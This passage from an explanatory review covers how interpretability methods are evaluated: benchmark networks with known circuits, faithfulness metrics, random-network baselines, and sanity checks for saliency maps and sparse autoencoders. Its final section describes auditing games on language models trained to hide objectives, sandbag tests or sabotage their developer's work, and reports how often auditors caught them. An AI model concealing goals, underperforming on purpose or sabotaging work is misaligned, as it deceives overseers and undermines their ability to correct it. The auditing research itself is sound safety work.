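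An earlier training method used only L₁ and L₃, so components outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the answer. L₂, the "strictness" loss, penalises the network whenever a swap in one of these leftover components changes the answer. L₃ ensures that the network also does the task when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main Tracr-based networks until they passed every matched swap and every leftover swap on validation data. Without the strictness loss, several components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

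Even so, researchers know less about these networks than about compiled ones. They know which heads and MLPs the answer depends on, but not how the parts inside a head divide the work. Gupta and colleagues trained the main networks by swapping one leftover component at a time, which could miss backups like those in GPT-2. For 69 later networks, they swapped about half of the leftover components at once to discourage backups. In some networks, zeroing a single leftover component often changed the answer, and in one case it always did. The researchers acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, although many in the field consider zero ablation unreliable.

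The weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. Gupta and colleagues compared the distributions of weights in one MLP for the task of counting "x". The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their network and the ordinary one was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, ablated the parts it rejected at various thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. The results for their networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

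### Which methods found the circuit

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main networks. The first three were ACDC, edge attribution patching, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points to get a better estimate. The other two were forms of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over either components or edges to decide which to keep. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

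ACDC did best overall, but only slightly better than the next-best methods. The table shows the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network beats another method's score on a randomly chosen network, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Method compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
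| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing at the level of components. Tests on networks with a known answer revealed one.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), edge attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged roughly two wrong edges per network on the same set of 16. About 75% of these errors were true edges it missed, an average of 1.65 per network. CircuitLasso, a new method that needs less compute, did about as well, and its errors were also mostly missed edges. These results are respectable, but the networks are tiny and each does only one thing.

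### When the true circuit scores badly

Researchers usually judge a circuit in an ordinary model by its faithfulness, but tests on networks with known circuits show that even the correct circuit can score badly. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all activations outside the true circuit with averages, only two of the 16 networks kept their full accuracy. A network that copies its input fell to 63%. The network that counts "x" never came within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and only 84% of its outputs were within 0.25. The researchers suspect that replacing so many activations at once puts a network into a state unlike any it normally enters.

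In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which researchers had published circuits in ordinary models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts. On new prompts, they then replaced the activations on connections outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They compared only circuits of equal size.

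On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients agreed with the model more often, on average, than the true circuit did. On the tenth, both always agreed with the model. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the true circuits, because Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component, useful or not, while a discovery method could choose the same number of edges more selectively. Even so, agreement with the model did not identify the true circuit.

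The faithfulness score also sometimes ranked a circuit above one that agreed with the model more often. The replacement values made a large difference. In a network that swaps neighbouring items in a list, replacing activations with zeros reversed the ranking in 72% of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one. The circuits wrongly ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average. With activations from other inputs as replacements, reversals affected at most 9% of such comparisons in any InterpBench network, and the average difference in agreement was under half a percentage point.

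Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the remaining parts. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which partly explains the high success rate, but each correction also had to work on prompts that the search had not used.

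### A benchmark of circuits in ordinary models

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks in its circuit track are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

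Participants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, or a ranking from which the organisers can construct them. Let *m* be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for an altered input. The faithfulness of circuit *C* in network *N* is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the whole model does. The benchmark summarises *f* across sizes in two ways. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of *f*, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

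The two measures can disagree when *f* exceeds 1, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the correct answer. If *f* were 2 at every size, CPR would be 2, which is excellent, and CMD would be 1, which is poor. On the names task in Gemma-2, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients reached a CPR of 3.20, meaning its circuits preferred the correct name about three times as strongly as the model did. Such circuits misdescribe the model, though they may be useful to someone who wants to improve performance.

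For most of this track, nobody knows the true mechanism, and the scores measure only faithfulness. The exception is InterpBench's network for the names task, which the benchmark scores by AUROC. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for both kinds of network. The best established method it lists had an AUROC of 0.81 on the known circuit, against 0.44 for a random ranking. On the same task in GPT-2, several methods reached a CMD of 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75.

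Methods that recover the known circuit well do not always get good faithfulness scores. Edge attribution patching with average activations as replacements had one of the best AUROCs, 0.78, but a poor CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2. The version that applies integrated gradients to the inputs had a CMD of only 0.03 on GPT-2, but its AUROC of 0.71 was the lowest of the established methods. The version that applies integrated gradients to the activations did well on both measures. The two measures were taken on different networks, and a single known circuit is a small sample, but the results suggest that a low CMD alone does not show that a method has found the right parts.

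In the shared task, three teams submitted eight circuit-discovery methods. The best improved CMD slightly, from values already close to zero, and improved CPR more. One team achieved the strongest CPR by combining the scores of several methods. Another did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

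Results from 2026 show the same disagreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on five Llama-3.1 tasks. RelP had the best CMD on three and the second best on two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns its importance scores and compared it with other methods on CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) then compared that method's published circuits with those from a new method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly from overshooting the model, but a far worse CMD, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Someone who compares methods on only one of these metrics could easily choose the wrong one for their purpose.

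### Looking for a variable that the task requires

The benchmark's other track tests how well a method finds the features that hold a causal variable. The organisers specify this variable in an algorithm for the task. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of successful swaps.

One task comes from RAVEL, a dataset for testing whether a method can separate the attributes of a thing. The benchmark uses the country, continent and language of cities. Suppose a method identifies certain features as representing "continent". Copying their values from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, but it should still answer "France" when asked for the country. Swapping the entire activation would fail the country test because it would also move Tokyo's other attributes.

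In the multiple-choice task, the variables are the position of the correct option and the letter the model outputs. In the addition task, the variable is whether to carry a one. The following scores for Gemma-2 are percentages averaged over layers and sets of test inputs, taken from the tables in Arad and colleagues.

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Option position | Answer letter |
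|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (distributed alignment search) | 75 | 57 | 62 | 31 | 77 | 95 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 33 | 63 | 84 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 32 | 51 | 73 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 32 | 52 | 57 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 | 29 | 44 | 61 |

"Neurons" here means the individual numbers in an activation. SAEs are meant to find better units, but averaged over layers, their features did worse than neurons in all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues report for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. In the best layer, SAE features did worse in nine of the 12 and slightly better in the other three. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same procedure learned from labelled examples which neurons or SAE features to swap.

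Distributed alignment search has an advantage over both because it uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. But the lack of labels doesn't fully explain the weak results for SAEs. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents another method that learns its units without labels, by describing the local shape of regions in activation space. On RAVEL, this method beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and beat selected neurons in five of six cases.

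In the shared task, a team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 75 to about 84 for the continent and from 58 to 70 for the country. Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The team's more flexible version used its extra network only during training, which may reduce this risk. It did no better on RAVEL than the team's simpler version. Arad and colleagues still want more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

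One such control is a comparison with random features, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports for a new method that learns where to intervene from examples of the desired behaviour. On the multiple-choice tasks, the best place to read the variable moved from the answer symbol in early layers to the last token in late ones, which makes sense. On RAVEL, the method's accuracy across layers followed that of a randomly chosen set of directions, so those scores are poor evidence that the method had isolated an attribute.

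A low score in this track could mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't have the variable being tested. A model that can name a city's continent must have information that determines the answer, but it may not store that information separately from the country. A model might also add two numbers without representing a carry, so the low scores for the carry in Gemma-2, where no method averaged above 33%, are hard to interpret. Comparisons between methods are safer. If one method isolates a variable and another doesn't, the second has missed something that was there, provided the first did not create it.

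### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

The main objection to constructed networks is that success on them may not predict success on the models people care about. Builders who train a network in the usual way cannot be sure which algorithm it has learned, but if they force it to learn a particular one, the result may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces.

Gupta and colleagues give some evidence for the objection. In most of their networks, swapping a component in the circuit nearly always changed the answer, while swapping one outside it almost never did. They then made the same kind of swaps in GPT-2 on the names task. Components in Wang and colleagues' published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the others, and some of the others had larger effects than some components in the circuit. These figures exclude the MLP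 in the first layer, which the published circuit does not cover and which changed the answer almost every time. The overlap may be partly because the published circuit is incomplete, but deciding which components belong in it is plainly harder than any task in InterpBench.

Geng and colleagues also found more errors in ordinary models when they compared pairs of circuits returned by the same discovery method, using replacement activations from other inputs. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 18.0% of pairs from ordinary models and 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench. The tasks differed as well as the networks, so the gap does not measure the effect of realism alone, but it suggests that error rates from constructed networks underestimate those in ordinary models.

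Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is still useful, because a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network with one task will not give faithful results in a large model with thousands of tasks. This argument is persuasive when the small network is easier in every way that matters to the method. It applies well to the missed edges, since nothing suggests that they would be easier to find in a larger network.

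The reply is weaker when the way a network is built introduces a difficulty. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap. This could explain why plain edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did so badly. If so, the method failed partly because of how the researchers built the networks, and it may do better on ordinary ones. A failure should therefore count against a method only after someone has checked for such side effects.

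Constructed networks can also lack the problem that a method was designed to solve. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on InterpBench because networks with one task have too few concepts to need overlapping directions. Other researchers have tested SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. The SAE results in *MIB* come from ordinary models, so they are harder to dismiss as artificial, but the known answer there is only a variable, not a full mechanism.

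Some newer work tries to make the artificial networks more realistic or to test more than a circuit's location. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to grade explanations of what each component does, something most circuit benchmarks don't cover. Other teams train full-sized language models to follow a hidden rule. These models are realistic, but the teams know only the rule, not how the model implements it.

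*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 networks that process natural language and activate exactly *K* neurons in each pass through an MLP. The layer's output is a sum of *K* known vectors, which gives SAEs a definite target to recover. This addresses the complaint that earlier test networks could not process ordinary text. But the design fixes only which neurons are active and what each adds to the output. It doesn't reveal what a neuron represents or which algorithm the network uses to predict the next word.

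## Comparisons with random and simple baselines

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to follow the photographs. They presented the result as a warning about statistics in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*.

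Scanning software divides a brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and tests each separately. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels will look active even when nothing is happening in any of them. Researchers can guard against this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold for significance by the number of tests. Once the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the salmon's active regions disappeared. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, criticizes how often people cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, and partly blames the study's only figure, which showed the uncorrected result. The study was meant to criticize the common failure to correct for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding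 and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 brain-imaging studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose with BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they found the main directions along which the activations varied and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. They marked every correlation whose *p*-value was below 0.05. About one test in twenty passes that threshold by chance, so testing many layers and directions will nearly always produce some apparent "sentiment directions". A correction for multiple tests should remove them, as it did for the salmon.

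The researchers also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. No statistical correction will remove this result, because it isn't a fluke. Even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", and a probe can learn which patterns tend to go with praise. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the input words, not from anything the network learned. Beating chance is therefore too easy a test for a claim about what a network has learned. It is better to compare the network with a similar one that hasn't learned it.

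### Choosing a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question, which researchers analyse in exactly the same way as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a standard statistical test. The researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the real network. She then creates *B* null models, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

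*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

The extra 1s count the real network as one of the candidates. If it were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among all *B* + 1, so it would come first by luck once in every *B* + 1 experiments on average. With *B* = 20, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null model ties with the real network, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With *B* = 100, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.0099.

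Twenty null models are enough for one test, but multiple tests require more. Testing all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction, for example, requires a *p* of at most 0.05/12 for a significant result, which takes at least 239 null models. The paper's experiments used 100.

The null model determines what a high score means. The paper lists several kinds, most of which need no new training.

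| Null model | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text are enough to produce the score |
| Trained embeddings, all other weights random | The information was already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The score does not depend on what that block learned |
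| Activations rotated at random | Any other set of axes would look just as meaningful as the neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels |
| Partly trained network | The model already had the property at that stage of training |

Some of these comparisons are useless for some claims. A rotation mixes the neurons together but keeps all distances and angles, so a linear probe does just as well afterwards. The comparison therefore helps only when the claim is about individual neurons. Shuffled labels are an easy baseline for probes to beat, since a probe on the random BERT would beat it too.

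The paper tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still capture sentiment, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a simple probe on activations averaged over a whole sentence may be a poor way to detect what BERT adds. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

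The third task was about geography. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and had taken this as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The paper repeated the experiment on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, keeping the trained embeddings in the null models and randomising the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model did learn some geography, since the embeddings are also learned, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

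### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Researchers who explain image classifiers had faced this problem some years earlier. They often use saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels of a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. The paper gives the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

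The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed a good deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost immediately. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a neural network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

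Two later papers found problems with using these tests to choose a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. The researchers made pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name one of them. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

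*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods on a different test, which blurred parts of the picture and checked whether the prediction changed as the map implied. One of the two reasons it gives for the disagreement is noise. The randomisation test rewards maps that look different before and after, and two maps of pure noise are about as different as maps can be. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in these networks are known to be noisy, which helps them pass.

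The second reason is that a network with random upper layers is still partly the old network, and a faithful explanation should change little if the model has changed little. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a common image classifier, some signals skip past each layer, and randomising one layer left the output scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

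Neither paper disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model it explains. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and a completely random one isn't explaining what the trained network learned. But among methods that pass the tests, a bigger change in the map doesn't make a method better, and the tests should not be used to rank them.

### Circuits against random circuits

For a circuit, the natural null model is another part of the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits this way. One handles sentences like the example about Mary and John, and two come from compiled Tracr programs. Of the other three, one completes a repeated sequence ("induction"), one chooses a year later than a given one ("greater-than") and one predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation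 ("docstring").

The researchers began with three strict tests. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. *Independence* requires that, once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score. *Minimality* requires every connection in the circuit to matter. To set a threshold for this, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the effect. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate how much effect removing an irrelevant connection has. A connection in the original circuit is probably unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect.

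| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: fraction of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are less damning than they look, because the equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails completely. The passes also need some caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests if the data show no significant problem, and a weak test can miss a real one. Shi and colleagues did not check how often this would happen.

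They also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between input and output. The names circuit and the greater-than circuit matched the model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the network. This is good evidence that the two circuits are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because even a very large random circuit can fail if it lacks a single vital connection. The researchers could also remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making the match worse.

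When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from an altered input, they got the nonsensical result that knocking out the names circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The same happened with the greater-than circuit, but not when they replaced the activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough by itself to judge a circuit. Without the random circuits for comparison, the large effect of the knockout would have looked like strong support for the circuit.

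### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well people or language models can label its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones, and a third was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

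For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the description to judge whether the marked words in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. With noise as input, the language model did little better than guessing. With random networks, its scores were often close to those for the trained network. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores did separate trained from random networks.

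The problem is that a feature that responds to one word is easy to label well enough to pass the test, even if the label makes it sound as if the feature responds to an idea. In a random version of the largest model, one feature was active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another feature responded to "Christian", mostly in the name of Hans Christian Andersen, and its description mentioned religion and technology.

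Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few words in every layer. In the trained network, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different words that still fitted a single description. SAE researchers hope to find features like these, and only the trained network had them. The average score does not show this difference. The researchers say their result does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

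Heap and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why random networks look so orderly. Suppose each input *x* is a sum of a few concepts from a long list, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the concepts' directions and most of the strengths in *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and still mostly zero. The sparse structure that an SAE finds in a random network's output may therefore have already been in the language. In experiments with small random networks, the outputs also looked fairly sparse when the inputs had no sparse structure, so the network may create some of this order. They leave open which effect matters more.

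This result is a limited test of SAEs. An SAE trained on a random network may be describing it faithfully, since such a network does very little except pass on its input words. The SAE would then be working, and the mistake would be to treat readable features as evidence of learned computation. To test the SAE itself, researchers need to corrupt the SAE rather than the network.

### Spoiling the autoencoder instead

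Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. They counted a true feature as found if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

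When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. But BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features, and the other two designs did about as badly. TopK, by contrast, found 99.9% of the features. It keeps exactly the same number of features active for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for other ways of rebuilding the activations.

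In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can miss most features and still explain most of the variance because, under the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all activity, while the rarest appear about once in 300,000 inputs. Missing a rare feature therefore barely affects reconstruction. This matters for anyone who hopes to use SAEs to find dangerous behaviour, which is presumably rare.

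The artificial features were independent of each other, and real ones probably are not. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. But the researchers doubt that TopK is better in general, because its advantage disappeared on real models.

There they had no true features to compare with, so they built three restricted SAEs. The *frozen decoder* keeps the features' directions random and learns only the encoder, the half of the SAE that sets the features' strengths. The *frozen encoder* keeps what each feature responds to random, apart from a threshold, and learns only the directions. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets the directions move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points must stay at 0.8 or above. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, a normal SAE should beat all three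 easily.

Korznikov and colleagues report that it does not. In their tests, the best handicapped version on each measure scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the version without the handicap, on how well a language model could label the features; 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature; and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model through its features. The following scores are for one design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters).

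| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The word "match" in the paper's summary is too strong. No single restricted version of the SAE matches the normal one on every task. The frozen decoder comes close at detecting concepts but is much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close at editing but is much worse at detecting concepts. Across all the models and layers in the study, with three training runs each, normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing, and they were better in all 30 on reconstruction.

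The handicaps are also milder than they sound. Detecting a concept depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for detection and labelling. It scored 0.64 on detection, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its features had a labelling score above 0.7. The frozen decoder's directions are also only partly random, because the researchers drew them to follow the overall pattern of variation in the model's real activations, which worked better.

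The soft-frozen decoder has even more room to learn. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was initially orthogonal to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but a feature may not need to point exactly at a concept to be useful for editing. They also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores are still surprisingly high for directions that moved so little.

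An edit that does nothing still gets an editing score of about 0.5. The score uses RAVEL, the dataset of attributes such as a city's country and language, and averages the share of attributes that changed when they should with the share that stayed the same when they should. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and about 1 on the second. In a later layer of Gemma-2 and in Llama-3, normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the handicapped ones 0.48 to 0.52. One SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, yet its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the normal SAE. Similar editing scores in these cases may only mean that neither kind of SAE changed much.

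Even with these reservations, the study gives good reason to distrust the usual scores. An SAE whose directions are stuck near random starting points can explain 79% of the variance. A language model can also label its features almost as well as those of a normal SAE (0.88 against 0.90 in the main comparison). The researchers noticed that ordinary training may work similarly. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, though most of its directions had hardly moved. It eventually reached 86%.

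A defender of SAEs could object that single features are the wrong thing to test, because a group of features may represent a concept together. When Korznikov and colleagues let a probe use the best five features for each concept, normal SAEs beat the best handicapped version in all six comparisons, by 3.0% to 7.9%. The researchers call this advantage marginal and add that relying on groups of features gives up much of the appeal of SAEs, since people label and adjust features one at a time. They do not conclude that SAEs are a dead end, but they ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the three handicapped versions alongside it, preferably several times, and to report the gap on each measure separately.

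### Cheaper methods

A method can beat every random baseline and still not be worth using if something simpler works as well. The edge detector was a simple baseline for saliency maps. For SAEs, the simple alternatives are probes on the original activations, plain instructions in the prompt, and individual neurons, which did better on average than SAEs in the comparisons by Arad and colleagues.

Korznikov and colleagues point to several other disappointing results from 2025. The studies they cite for poor generalisation include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model (changing its behaviour by altering its activations or instructions), and they state in the title that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results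 on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

These comparisons are most convincing when someone already knows what to look for. A company that wants to detect one kind of harmful request can collect examples and train a probe on the raw activations, and it has little reason to train an SAE with 70,000 features first. But a probe needs labelled examples of the concept it detects. SAEs are supposed to find concepts that nobody has thought of, and a benchmark made of labelled concepts cannot measure how well they do that.

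## Tests on models with a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. This tests whether a method helps people notice something they had not thought to look for, which benchmarks of labelled concepts cannot test. Researchers often call models with a planted behaviour "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

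### Games with human investigators

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model to write whatever scores well with reward models, the automated graders used in training, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. The investigators' techniques included SAEs, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

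This is encouraging, but the game did not test for false alarms, because it had no harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them. One team prepared five versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. Two were sandbagging, which means they concealed their abilities by doing worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A team of three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and apply probes. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right, compared with an average of two and a half for coin flips.

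*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier test. The researchers trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to make the sabotage hard to detect, and mixed them with two benign versions. One person, working with an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

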